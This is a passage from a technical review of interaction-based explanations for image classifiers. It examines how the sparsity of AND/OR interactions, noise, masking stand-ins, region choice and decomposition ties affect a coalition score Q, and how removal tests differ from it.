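Zhang, Ren and Lou analysed VGG-16 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. They took one picture from each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and analysed ten regions in each picture. They also analysed language models and a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect exceeded 2% of the average difference in output between the full and the fully masked input. Across all these models, the average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, or from 0.5% to 4% of the list.

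They then used only the 100 strongest effects and a constant to predict the network's output on every masked input. R², the share of the variation in output that the predictions capture, was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models.

In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested the same types of network that Zheng and colleagues scored: VGG-11, ResNet-20 and a seven-layer fully connected network. They found about 45.6 salient interactions per CIFAR-10 picture and 21.8 per MNIST picture. If the 45.6 interactions each joined four of the ten regions and were spread evenly, a given triple of regions would lie inside only one or two of them. A reader could then name the interactions behind the triple's Q score, although losing one could change the score a great deal.

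The search produces some of this sparsity, because it looks for the list whose effects have the smallest total size. For any function, at least one such list has no more non-zero effects than there are outputs to match, so about half of the 2,048 effects can always be zero. The search does not guarantee the further drop from about 1,000 non-zero effects to 79 or fewer.

If the outputs were purely random, the 100 largest of the 1,024 coefficients in the Fourier representation described below would capture only about 43% of their variation. An R² of 0.997 therefore suggests that the networks' outputs have real structure.

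That sparse structure need not include any units. If each region added a fixed amount regardless of which other regions were visible, ten effects would give an R² of 1, and every group of two or more regions would have Q = 0. Sparsity makes the scores readable, but to show that the network combines regions, a researcher would need to know how much of the R² comes from effects that involve several regions.

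A network can also follow a simple rule that AND and OR interactions describe badly. Suppose a classifier adds 1 point for "lorry" when at least two of four wheels are visible. Describing this rule with OR interactions alone takes four effects of +1, one for each set of three wheels, and an effect of −3 for all four. The four wheels then have a Q of only 3/7 (about 0.43), although the classifier treats them as a single feature. Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network has learned.

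### What many tiny effects do to Q

The number of salient interactions sets no useful limit on the total size of the others, all of which enter Q. If 79 of the 2,048 effects are salient and each of the other 1,969 is only a twentieth of the salience threshold, those 1,969 still total about twice the difference in output between the full and the masked picture.

Small fluctuations in the output can create such effects, because independent errors build up in interactions among many regions. For a set of ten regions, the typical error in an AND effect is 32 times the error in one output. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this noise can destroy sparsity.

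Suppose the only real effect in a picture joins three of the ten regions and adds 1 point. Now add an independent random error to every output, assign the whole output to AND interactions, and require an exact match. The approximate scores are:

| Typical error in each output, as a share of the real effect | Q of the true trio | Q with one member replaced by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
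| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the real effect alone still predicts the outputs with an R² of 0.999, but Q barely separates the true unit from the wrong one. Scores computed from the full list can therefore be unreliable even when a short list has a high R².

Real errors are probably less harmful than this. Two masked images that differ by one region probably have similar errors, which partly cancel in the formula. The extraction's tolerance for small mismatches also removes some noise. Zhang, Ren and Lou set this tolerance at 2% of the average difference in output, which would cover about 95% of the errors in the last row.

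Deleting small effects after an exact extraction would not work as well. With errors of 1%, even an effect among three regions has a typical error of 2.8%, above the salience threshold. Researchers who publish a Q score should therefore report the tolerance and how the score changes with it.

### Two conditions that favour sparsity

Zhang, Ren and Lou also try to explain why interactions are sparse. For each number of visible regions, they average the output over all masked images with that many visible. Their explanation relies on two conditions. The first, monotonicity, is that this average rises as more regions become visible. The second, smoothness, is that the average gain from one more region does not change abruptly as more are revealed.

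They report that both conditions hold for most inputs but give no percentage in the text. Ren, Gao and colleagues give figures for an earlier version of the theory, but only for language models. Monotonicity held for 84.5% to 89.9% of 1,000 sentences, depending on the model. The other sentences also had sparse interactions, averaging 43 to 80 per sentence, compared with 29 to 51 for the monotonic ones. Sparsity therefore does not require monotonicity, at least in language models.

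The conditions restrict only the averages, and very different lists can produce the same averages. For instance, a network could have many strong pair effects, half positive and half negative, that cancel when averaged. The theory handles this with a quantity η, the share of the total effect that remains after positive and negative effects among sets of the same size cancel. The upper limit on the number of salient interactions is

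U = M / (η · ε)

where ε is the salience threshold and M is the smallest total effect that could produce the averages. If η is close to zero, the limit is too high to be useful.

Zhang, Ren and Lou measure η but do not derive it, so the explanation still depends partly on observation. In the image networks, η averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 in more than 86.9% of pictures. At the average value, the effects in a picture total at least about four times the net difference in output. With a threshold of 2% of that difference, the theory's limit on the number of strong interactions cannot be below about 200, so the networks are sparser than the theory requires. Because R(i) is computed on net effects, the heavy cancellation is also a reason to report R′(i) alongside it.

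### Whether the same interactions recur

If salient interactions were only noise, they would rarely recur from one picture to the next. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested whether they recur in a ResNet-50 trained to detect eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They divided each of 50 faces into nine parts, such as the nose, the mouth and each eye, and listed the 100 interactions that were most often salient. On average, these covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face.

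The test description includes no mention of a separate set of faces, so the list was probably chosen from the same pictures it was tested on, which would have given it an advantage. But this advantage is too small to explain the result. If each face had 40 salient interactions drawn at random from the 1,022 possible, the 100 most frequent would cover only about a quarter of the salient interactions. The network therefore does seem to reuse combinations of facial parts. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, where the same grid cell can show a horse's ear in one picture and grass in the next.

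Zhang, Ren and Lou also asked whether two networks learn the same interactions. They split the training pictures of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, into two halves and trained a VGG-16 on each. They counted an interaction as generalisable if it was salient in both networks, with the same sign, for the same picture. More than 70% of the total effect was generalisable for single regions, compared with 32.75% for sets of six regions.

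This matters most for large coalitions. The numerator of Q for a group of six includes only interactions among six or more regions, so much of the group's score may come from effects that a second network would not share. A high score could still be faithful, since an effect peculiar to one network is part of what that network computes, but it would be weak evidence that networks in general treat the group as a unit. To make that broader claim, a researcher should train the network again on different pictures and score the same group.

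Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, found a similar decline when they compared interactions in training and test pictures. In VGG-11, VGG-13 and ResNet-20, the interactions from the two sets had less in common the more regions they involved. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training pictures that do not carry over to new ones.

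Noise is another possible explanation for the decline, because errors in the output also grow with the number of regions. Cheng and colleagues found that slightly disturbing a picture changed effects among many regions more than effects among few. This fits either explanation, since overfitted patterns and noise are both likely to be unstable. Adding known errors to one network's outputs and extracting its interactions again would show how much of the decline noise alone can produce.

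Averages can also hide large differences between pictures. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that, as overfitting began, complex interactions with opposing effects appeared in only some pictures, and that these pictures differed from network to network. A coalition score for one of these pictures would depend on many effects that cancel each other out, even if the network's interactions were simple on average.

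### Networks before training

Comparing a network before and after training can show whether sparsity comes from learning. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked AlexNet and several VGG networks through training on four image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Before training, most of the strength was in interactions among a medium number of regions. Training first removed these and strengthened interactions among few regions, then gradually added interactions among more regions.

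The pattern before training is roughly what we would expect if every set of regions had an equal effect. Middle-sized sets would then dominate because there are more of them, since ten regions form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. The change during training is good evidence that learning shapes the interactions and that the extraction does not simply impose the same pattern on every network.

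However, Ren, Zhang and colleagues compare only the relative strength of interactions of each size, after rescaling the total at every stage. They do not compare the number of salient interactions before and after training, which would test more directly whether trained networks are unusually sparse. This would only require running the same extraction on an untrained copy of the network.

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report strong low-order and high-order interactions in trained image networks and weak ones in between. This does not necessarily contradict the pattern above, because they define "order" as the number of other regions visible when they measure the joint effect of a pair. A simple AND effect between two regions contributes equally at every such order, so strong high-order interactions do not imply that the network combines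 many regions.

### Checks by other groups

All the counts for image classifiers above come from Quanshi Zhang's laboratory and its collaborators. A group at the University of California, Berkeley independently found sparse AND interactions, but in other kinds of model. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) computed every AND interaction among about 20 inputs for a breast-cancer classifier and two language models. A few thousand of the roughly one million interactions were enough to bring R² close to 1.

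This supports sparsity as a proportion, since a few thousand is less than 1% of the list. But it is still far more than the 10 to 79 effects that Zhang, Ren and Lou found among nine or ten inputs, which makes the list harder to read. The difference may be partly due to the larger number of inputs and partly to the lack of OR interactions, each of which can replace many AND effects.

An independent count of the interactions in image networks is feasible. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) divides ImageNet pictures into 16 patches and runs a vision transformer, a common alternative to networks such as VGG and ResNet, on all 65,536 masked versions of each picture. It does this to compute exact values for a different measure of interaction, but the same outputs would be enough to count AND and OR interactions and score every group of patches.

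### Beyond ten regions

If interactions are sparse, a researcher may be able to find the important ones without running the network on every masked image. The Sparse Möbius Transform of Kang, Erginbas and colleagues does this for AND interactions. It chooses masked inputs so that the unknown effects fall into groups, and each measurement gives the sum of one group. When a group contains only one large effect, further measurements identify it. The algorithm then subtracts that effect from the other sums that include it. This can leave another large effect alone in its group, which the algorithm identifies in the same way.

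Members of the same team later concluded that this algorithm fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses Fourier coefficients instead. The coefficient for a set compares outputs when an even number of its regions are visible with outputs when an odd number are. Every masked image has the same small weight in this comparison, so independent errors tend to average out. SPEX also chooses its masks using an error-correcting code from telecommunications, which helps it identify the right sets from imperfect measurements.

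The published settings would require about 23,000 runs for the full grid of 64 cells, instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Those runs would take a little over two seconds at 10,000 images a second. But the method depends on sparsity, and Kang, Butler and colleagues warn that it can fail without it.

SPEX was applied to one photograph, of a dog playing with a basketball, which a vision-language model had described correctly. Patches of the dog and patches of the ball had positive joint effects. Different parts of the dog had negative joint effects, which indicates that they were partly interchangeable as evidence. This plausibly explains the description, but one example cannot show how often image networks work this way.

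*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by a further factor of about ten. The method runs the model on random masks, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees. For 64 regions, the paper's settings would require about 800 to 3,100 runs.

ProxySPEX was tested on captioned photographs using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. Each example had 60 to 85 inputs, made up of image patches and words. About 200 coefficients predicted the output as well as a much longer list did. ProxySPEX also predicted the output better than a model that added up the effects of individual inputs. The predictions were checked on 1,000 further masks per example, which is a stronger test than checking them on the masks used for fitting. This is the best evidence from outside Zhang's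 laboratory that an image-processing model has sparse interactions, although the task was not classification and some of the inputs were words.

ProxySPEX works well partly because large coefficients tend to come in families. If a set has a large coefficient, the sets formed by leaving out one of its members usually do too. Such a family does not necessarily mean a low Q, which falls when parts of a group have effects without the rest. A single AND interaction among three regions is a perfect unit with Q = 1, but it still produces a family of eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, including the empty set.

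To compute Q, a researcher would have to convert the coefficients back into AND and OR interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues describe the conversion to AND interactions as straightforward, but it can bring back the noise that the Fourier method kept small. It multiplies the coefficients by 2 for every region in the set, so for a set of six, an error in a coefficient becomes 64 times larger. Separating AND from OR interactions is also difficult, because the usual search adjusts a separate number for every masked image, and 64 regions have far too many masked images for that.

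A simple test of this approach would use images with ten regions. A researcher could compute Q from all 1,024 outputs, estimate it from a few hundred outputs with a sparse method, and compare the two rankings of all 120 triples. If the rankings disagreed, there would be little reason to trust the estimates for images with 64 regions.

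## How masking, region size and decomposition change the scores

Computing Q requires choosing how to mask a region, where to draw its borders, and how to divide the output between AND and OR interactions. Each of these choices can change Q, in one case from 0 to 1, even though the network and the image stay the same.

### How a classifier reacts to gaps

A convolutional network, such as VGG-11 or ResNet-20, slides small filters across the whole picture, so it cannot skip a region. A removed region has to be filled with something, and the network processes the filling as part of the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on ResNet-50 by blacking out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. As more patches went black, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton.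 They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original one. Tests with other fillings, other patch sizes and superpixels led to similar conclusions.

Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they split the image into patches, called tokens, and can process any subset of them. The analyst can therefore drop the hidden tokens. The small transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of images that transformers still classify correctly after losing tokens, while ResNet-50 assigns the masked versions to plausible but wrong classes. Token dropping does not work for the convolutional networks that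 Zheng and colleagues scored.

The colour used to fill masked regions also matters. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain ResNet-50's predictions with eight different fill colours, and compared the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. Q may well be sensitive to colour in these networks too, because LIME, though not a coalition score, starts from the same kind of masked outputs.

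The size of the problem depends on how much of the image the analysis hides. The values in the table are averages over all 1,024 masked images, assuming that the regions outside the analysis stay visible.

| Regions analysed | Largest share hidden | Average share hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cells of an 8 × 8 grid | 16% | 8% |
| Ten blocks of a 5 × 5 grid | 40% | 20% |
| Ten regions of 8 × 8 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture | 63% | 31% |

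If Zheng and colleagues used the design in the first row, their masked images stayed fairly close to real photographs, but most of the evidence for the class remained visible throughout.

A network's reaction to the mask itself can look like cooperation between regions. Suppose ten regions each add 1 point to "horse" independently, but the network subtracts 5 points whenever the picture contains a black square. Only the complete picture avoids this penalty, so extracting AND interactions gives an effect of +5 among all ten regions. Every group of two or more regions then has Q = 5/(5 + 10) = 0.33, even though the network doesn't combine any parts of the horse. Comparing groups of equal size within one picture helps somewhat, because the penalty raises all their scores.

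### Comparing stand-ins

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, proposed a test that bears directly on interactions. A good stand-in should remove the AND effects that involve a hidden region without creating new ones. They divided 20 MNIST and 20 CIFAR-10 pictures into 8 × 8 grids, masked random cells, and added up the sizes of the AND effects that remained. They then subtracted the total for white noise and divided by the total for the original picture. A lower ratio is better:

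| Stand-in | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value over the dataset | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred copy of the region | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the visible regions | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

A ratio above 1 means the masked pictures had more effects than the originals, even after correcting for noise. Among the first three stand-ins, zeros did worst on MNIST and best on CIFAR-10, while the average did the opposite, so a stand-in that works on one dataset may fail on another.

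The learned values come from a search for stand-ins that minimise effects among small sets of regions. The ratio also counts those effects, which partly explains why the learned values have low ratios. A test on 100 synthetic functions with known correct stand-ins gives better evidence. The search recovered 98% to 99% of those stand-ins. On a decision tree for MNIST with known Shapley values, the learned values raised accuracy from about 93% to 97%.

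By suppressing effects among few regions, learned stand-ins may shift weight towards effects among many, which raise Q for every group, including arbitrary ones. A study that uses them should therefore recalculate the chance level.

Stand-ins can fail by leaving something behind. Ren and colleagues give the example of a bird's head made up of a forehead, eyes and a beak. If blurring the forehead leaves enough of it to trigger part of the network's response, the extraction will credit that part to the eyes and beak alone. The effect on Q can be severe. Suppose the network responds to k regions only as a group, but hiding each region multiplies the response by r instead of removing it. If the extraction uses only AND interactions, then

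Q = (1 − r)ᵏ / (1 − rᵏ)

| Response that survives hiding one region | Q of a pair | Q of a trio | Q of a group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

A weak stand-in thus makes a true unit look like a loose collection of parts, and large groups suffer most.

A stand-in can also overshoot and create new effects. Ren and colleagues take the function (p − 2)(q − 3) with p = 3 and q = 4. Replacing p with 2 or q with 3 makes the product zero, which leaves a single joint effect of 1. If both stand-ins are 1 instead, the fully masked product is (1 − 2)(1 − 3) = 2, and the AND effects become −4 for p, −3 for q and +6 for the pair. Q falls from 1 to 6/13 = 0.46. If the extraction also allows OR interactions, the smallest list gives 6/7 = 0.86, which is closer to the correct value of 1. In images, the shape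 of the mask can also create new effects. For instance, three black regions in a row can form a line that the network responds to.

Inpainting is one way to fill masked regions with values that are likely given the visible regions. The realistic content should avoid strange lines and colours, but it can also hide how the classifier combines regions. Suppose a classifier needs both an ear and a muzzle to recognise a horse, and the inpainting model can redraw either one from the other. The output then reaches its full value when either one is visible, because the inpainting model adds knowledge about horses that the visible pixels do not contain. As a result, the masked outputs follow an OR rule even though the network follows an AND rule.

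*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) presents a method that assigns Shapley values to shapes found in an image. It tries six stand-ins for removed shapes on ImageNet photographs and satellite images, using two tests. One test restores the shapes in order of importance and rewards a fast recovery of the prediction, while the other removes them and rewards a fast fall.

| Stand-in | Restoring shapes (higher is better) | Removing shapes (lower is better) |
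|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the picture | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Random noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

Black did worst on both tests, mainly because of the satellite images. The average colour did best on the first test but second worst on the other. Scores on the first test varied by 0.096 across stand-ins, whereas the method beat its closest rival on that test by only 0.029 in the main ImageNet comparison, although Prabhakaran and colleagues call their method highly robust to the choice of stand-in. They used the same stand-in to compute and test each explanation, so the scores do not show which stand-in gives the most accurate account of the network.

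### Hiding features instead of pixels

Zhang, Ren and Lou mask a region by writing fixed numbers into an early layer of the network. In VGG-16 they do this after the fourth layer of filters, where the image is a 112 × 112 grid with one number per filter at each position. In the ResNets they do it after the first group of blocks, on a 56 × 56 grid.

This avoids black squares in the picture but makes the borders of the hidden region less precise. In VGG-16, each position already depends on a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, so positions just outside a hidden block retain information from up to 6 pixels inside a 44-pixel-wide block. In ResNet-18, each position depends on 43 × 43 pixels, so the leak can reach about 20 pixels into a 40-pixel-wide block. Pixels near the edge of a patch usually have little influence, so the share of information that survives is probably much less than half. But if even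 10% survived, the Q of a three-region unit would fall to 0.73.

The fixed numbers may also be unlike the inputs the later layers received during training. A researcher could check this by hiding blocks of background and seeing whether the prediction shifts towards unrelated classes, as ResNet-50's did with black patches.

### When one region becomes several

A single region always has Q = 1. If the analyst divides it into smaller cells, it becomes a coalition, and its score can fall. When the analyses of large regions and small cells both use AND interactions and the same stand-in, the effect of a set of large regions equals the sum of the effects of every set of small cells that includes at least one cell from each of those regions and none from any other. Merging cells therefore hides the separate effects within a region and lets positive and negative effects cancel.

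In the worked example, the horse image, which had four regions, had effects of +6 for the ear, muzzle and neck, +2 for the ear and muzzle, −2 for the ear and grass, and +1 for the ear alone. Merging the ear and muzzle into a head region leaves three effects, which are +6 for the head and neck, +3 for the head alone, and −2 for the head and grass.

| Part of the picture | Q with ear and muzzle separate | Q with ear and muzzle merged |
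|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.75 | 1 |
| Head and neck | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Head and grass | 0 | 0.25 |

Both columns use the same pixels, network and outputs. The head and grass score 0 in the finer analysis because the grass interacts with the ear but not with the muzzle. Merging the ear and muzzle removes this distinction.

A finer grid can also isolate pixels that the network ignores. If a large cell contains an ear and a strip of sky, the ear makes the whole cell relevant. After a split, the sky may have its own cell, and any annotated group that includes this cell will score 0.

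Zheng and colleagues used one division for all their pictures, so their results do not show how much the scores of real networks change with the division. A full test takes a lot of computation. If an 8 × 8 grid becomes a 16 × 16 grid, each cell becomes four, and ten regions become 40. An exact analysis would then need about 1.1 trillion runs, which would take three and a half years at 10,000 images a second. Keeping only ten of the smaller cells would be feasible, but they would cover only 4% of the picture, and a head that took up three of the original cells would no longer fit because it would need 12 of the smaller ones.

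Merging regions takes much less computation, because the 1,024 outputs for ten regions already include every output needed to analyse any merger of them. A researcher can merge two neighbouring cells, repeat the extraction for the resulting nine regions, and see how the other groups' scores change without running the network again. Moving the grid by half a cell would be another useful check, but it requires 1,024 new runs for each picture.

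### Squares, segments and nested shapes

Square cells cut across ears, legs and fences, whereas data-driven segments are meant to follow their edges. *ShapBPT* builds a tree of segments by starting from single pixels and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring areas with the lowest penalty. The penalty is higher for areas that are large, have long borders or cover a wide range of colours. The method then uses its runs of the classifier to split the segments with the most credit. The standard alternative halves rectangles along their longer side, regardless of what the image shows.

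*ShapBPT* reports that its segments consistently beat the rectangles in its tests. On four of the five datasets in the comparison by Prabhakaran and colleagues, the segments did better than the rectangles when the test removed regions but worse when it restored them. On ImageNet, for example, switching from rectangles to segments improved the removal score from 0.280 to 0.175 but lowered the restoration score from 0.847 to 0.792. These tests measure how well each method ranks regions by importance, so they provide only indirect evidence about Q. They show that a better fit to the edges in a picture does not guarantee a better explanation.

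Masking a segment can also leave its outline visible. The network may still detect an ear from a grey patch with the ear's exact outline, whereas a grey square hides the outline too. In an analysis with Q, the remaining outline could lower the score of a true unit in the same way as an incomplete blur.

MorphoSHAP uses shapes that can lie inside one another. It finds connected areas that are brighter or darker than a series of thresholds, fills their holes, and discards shapes that overlap too much with those already chosen. A pixel stays visible if any shape containing it is visible.

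This works for ranking shapes, but it would distort Q. Suppose a network only adds up evidence from separate pixels, and a large shape contributes 6 points, 2 of which come from a smaller shape inside it. Showing the small shape adds 2 points if the large one is hidden and nothing if the large one is visible. In the smallest list, this becomes an OR effect of 2 for the pair and a separate effect of 4 for the large shape, so the pair has Q = 2/6 = 0.33. This joint effect comes from the overlap and not from the network, so Q needs regions that do not overlap.

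Prabhakaran and colleagues also varied the size bands into which they sort shapes. With four equal bands, the restoration score was 0.737 and the removal score 0.455. With eight bands on a logarithmic scale, which distinguishes more finely among small shapes, the scores were 0.898 and 0.194. Both differences are larger than those between the six stand-ins. The cause is not entirely clear, because they describe the bands in one appendix as labels that do not affect which shapes the method extracts, and in another as changing the number and size of the shapes. The results fit the second description, since labels alone could not change the scores. If so, the choice of regions mattered more here than the colour of the mask.

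### The same outputs can give any value of Q

Even with the masked images and regions fixed, the AND–OR split can still change Q. The criterion that Li and Zhang use, the smallest total effect, reaches a tie in the earlier additivity example, where two regions each add 5 points independently. Two separate effects describe the output as well as an AND effect and an OR effect on the pair do, and infinitely many equally small lists lie between them:

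| Separate effect of each region | AND effect of the pair | OR effect of the pair | Total size | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Every row reproduces all four outputs exactly, so the outputs and the sparsity criterion together allow any Q from 0 to 1 and any ψ from 0 to 10.

With two regions, this kind of tie occurs whenever each region raises the output both on its own and when the other is already visible. The two-region horse meets this condition, since the head adds 3 or 5 points and the body adds 1 or 3, depending on whether the other is visible. Its smallest lists give the head and body a Q anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67.

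In practice, the starting point can determine which of the tied lists the search finds. Starting with every γ at zero already gives separate effects for the two independent regions, so Q should stay near 0. For the horse, a search that moves downhill in small steps from zero first reaches a list with Q = 0.33. In both cases the search tends towards the list with the least joint effect, which is a sensible default. The ties prove that the criterion does not determine the scores, but published scores could still be correct.

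The experiment with known formulas provides little reassurance on this point. A formula has only one smallest list if every product in it has a positive weight and at least two inputs, so such formulas cannot expose the ambiguity. All the effects in a smallest list for such a formula must be positive or zero. Any OR effect would therefore raise the output when a single input is visible, but the formula gives zero in that case. Adding single-input terms, as in a + b + ab, would make the test harder.

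With ten regions, finding the ties requires a computer. Because no effect changes sign among the lists that tie for the smallest size, finding the lowest and highest Q they allow is a standard linear optimisation problem. Researchers could publish this range next to the score. A range of 0.70 to 0.75 would mean that the ambiguity hardly matters for that group, and a range of 0.1 to 0.9 that the score depends mainly on how the search began. Restarting the search from several random values of γ would be a cruder check.

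A different problem arises when either of two regions is enough, as with the two ears. A single OR effect gives Q = 1, while the three-entry AND list gives 0.33. The sign of ψ also changes. If either region adds 5 points, ψ is 5 with the OR effect and −5 with the AND list. The total sizes are 5 and 15, so there is no tie, and a search that allows both types will choose the OR effect.

The difference matters when comparing studies that use different types of interaction. Ren and colleagues measured only AND effects when they compared stand-ins, and the sparse methods for larger numbers of regions also produce AND effects most easily. For k interchangeable regions, an AND-only list gives Q = 1/(2ᵏ − 1) (0.14 for three regions and 0.07 for four), while an OR effect gives 1. Photographs contain much redundant evidence, so scores from AND-only studies could be much lower for this reason alone.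 For the inpainted ear and muzzle, Q would fall from 1 to 0.33 if the analyst left out OR interactions.

### Settings that a study should report

Readers can compare two sets of scores only if they know how each study handled these choices. The right-hand column lists what Zheng and colleagues report for their experiment on photographs.

| Setting | What to report | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
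| Stand-in | Its value, and whether it replaces pixels or features | Not stated for images |
| Regions | Their size in pixels, their shape and how the analyst chose them | "8 × 8 regions", with ten picked by hand |
| Rest of the picture | Whether it stays visible in the masked images | Not stated for images; visible in the Go experiment |
| Output | Log-odds or raw class score, and for which class | Log-odds of the correct class |
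| Interactions | AND only, or both types | Both types |
| Search | Starting values, permitted error and stopping rule | Not stated; Li and Zhang suggest starting at zero and allowing a 5% error |

Some of these choices take little compute to test. Repeating a ten-region analysis with eight stand-in colours takes 8,192 runs, which is less than a second at 10,000 images a second, plus the time for eight extractions. If, with every colour, the annotated group ranks near the top of all groups of its size, the result is unlikely to come from one particular mask. If its rank changes with the colour, the study should report the spread instead of a single score.

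## Removing and restoring regions

The usual way to check whether a highlighted region drives a prediction is to hide it and see how far the output falls. These removal tests use the same kind of masked images as the coalition scores, but they measure how much a region or group matters, whereas R(i), R′(i) and Q(S) measure whether the members of a group act together.

### How the tests work

Deletion starts from an explanation that ranks pixels or regions by importance. The researcher hides them in order, most important first, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a small area under the output curve counts as success. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) also runs the test in reverse, hiding the least important pixels first, in which case the output should stay high.

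Insertion starts from a fully masked image and restores the most important regions first, so a larger area under the model's output curve is better. *ShapBPT* uses both insertion and deletion, and rescales the outputs to the range 0 to 1 so that every image counts equally.

ROAD is a version of deletion that estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise, which makes the outline of the mask harder for the network to detect. The researcher then plots how fast the network's accuracy over many pictures falls as more pixels are removed. Mehrotra and colleagues report the area above this curve, so higher scores are better.

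Faithfulness correlation uses the size of each region's credit, not just its rank. The researcher hides a random set of regions, records the drop in the model's output, and adds up the credit that the explanation gave to those regions. The score is the correlation between the drops and the summed credits over many random sets. Gevaert and colleagues call the same kind of test Sensitivity-n, where n is the number of pixels hidden each time. They also propose hiding whole segments, which gave clearer results on large images.

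In the four-region horse example, the Shapley values are 3 for the ear, 3 for the muzzle, 2 for the neck and −1 for the grass. Across the six possible pairs of regions, the summed Shapley values range from 1 to 6 and the actual losses from 4 to 8. The two correlate imperfectly (0.73), even though the Shapley values are exact.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a single set S, so they need no ranking. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* defines sufficiency as the probability of the class when only S is visible, and necessity as one minus the probability when S is hidden. Comprehensiveness, which comes from research on language models, is the fall in probability when S is hidden. In that research, sufficiency usually means the fall in probability when everything except S is hidden, so low values are good. For the horse's ear and muzzle, the probability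 of "horse" is 0.98 in the full picture, 0.50 with only the pair visible and 0.05 with the pair hidden. Sufficiency is therefore 0.50 by the first definition, necessity is 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.93.

Results also depend on the scale used for the model's output. A fall in log-odds from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, and it affects the ROAD score only if the predicted class changes. Coalition scores normally use log-odds, so a removal test compared with them should too.

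### What removal measures in a group

Hiding S removes every AND interaction that touches S, because each of them needs all its regions. It removes an OR interaction only if all the interaction's regions lie inside S, since any region left visible keeps the effect going. The loss is therefore

v(N) − v(N ∖ S) = Σ I_and(T) over every T that touches S + Σ I_or(T) over every T inside S

Showing only S reverses the roles:

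v(S) − v(∅) = Σ I_and(T) over every T inside S + Σ I_or(T) over every T that touches S

All four effects in the horse example are of the AND type, and all four touch the ear or the muzzle. Hiding the pair therefore costs 6 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 7. Showing only the pair gains 2 + 1 = 3, because the largest effect also needs the neck. The table gives the results for every pair:

| Pair | Loss when hidden | Gain when shown alone | Q |
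|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle and neck | 8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ear and muzzle | 7 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ear and neck | 7 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Ear and grass | 7 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Muzzle and grass | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Neck and grass | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any one of three pairs causes the same loss of 7, although their Q scores range from 0.33 to 0.75. Removing the muzzle and grass causes nearly as large a loss, even though these two regions never interact. Showing only the muzzle and neck, the pair with the highest Q, produces no gain because every effect that involves either region also depends on the ear.

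A pair's loss differs from its gain only because of interactions between the pair and the rest of the picture. For the ear and muzzle, the difference is 7 − 3 = 4, the sum of the +6 shared with the neck and the −2 shared with the grass. Neither test shows how the patches within a group interact, because both hide or restore the whole group at once. The loss could therefore be large for two important but independent patches, where Q = 0, and almost zero for an unimportant joint pair, where Q = 1.

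A researcher can also hide the two regions of a pair separately to see how they interact. Hiding the ear alone lowers the score by 7 and hiding the muzzle alone lowers it by 8, for a total of 15, but hiding both lowers it by only 7. The difference of 8, called the overlap, is the sum of the two effects that need both regions, +6 and +2. In general, the overlap for a pair equals the total of the AND effects that contain both regions, minus the OR effect of that pair alone. A positive overlap suggests that each region's effect depends on the other being visible, and a negative overlap suggests that either region can substitute for the other. Independent regions have an overlap of zero.

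This check needs only four outputs and is calculated directly from them, so it avoids the ambiguity in the AND–OR split. The two independent patches have an overlap of 0 whichever of the tied lists the extraction finds, whereas their Q can be anything from 0 to 1. But the overlap cannot replace Q, because positive and negative effects can cancel in it and it leaves out partial interactions.

### Why a ranking of single regions falls short

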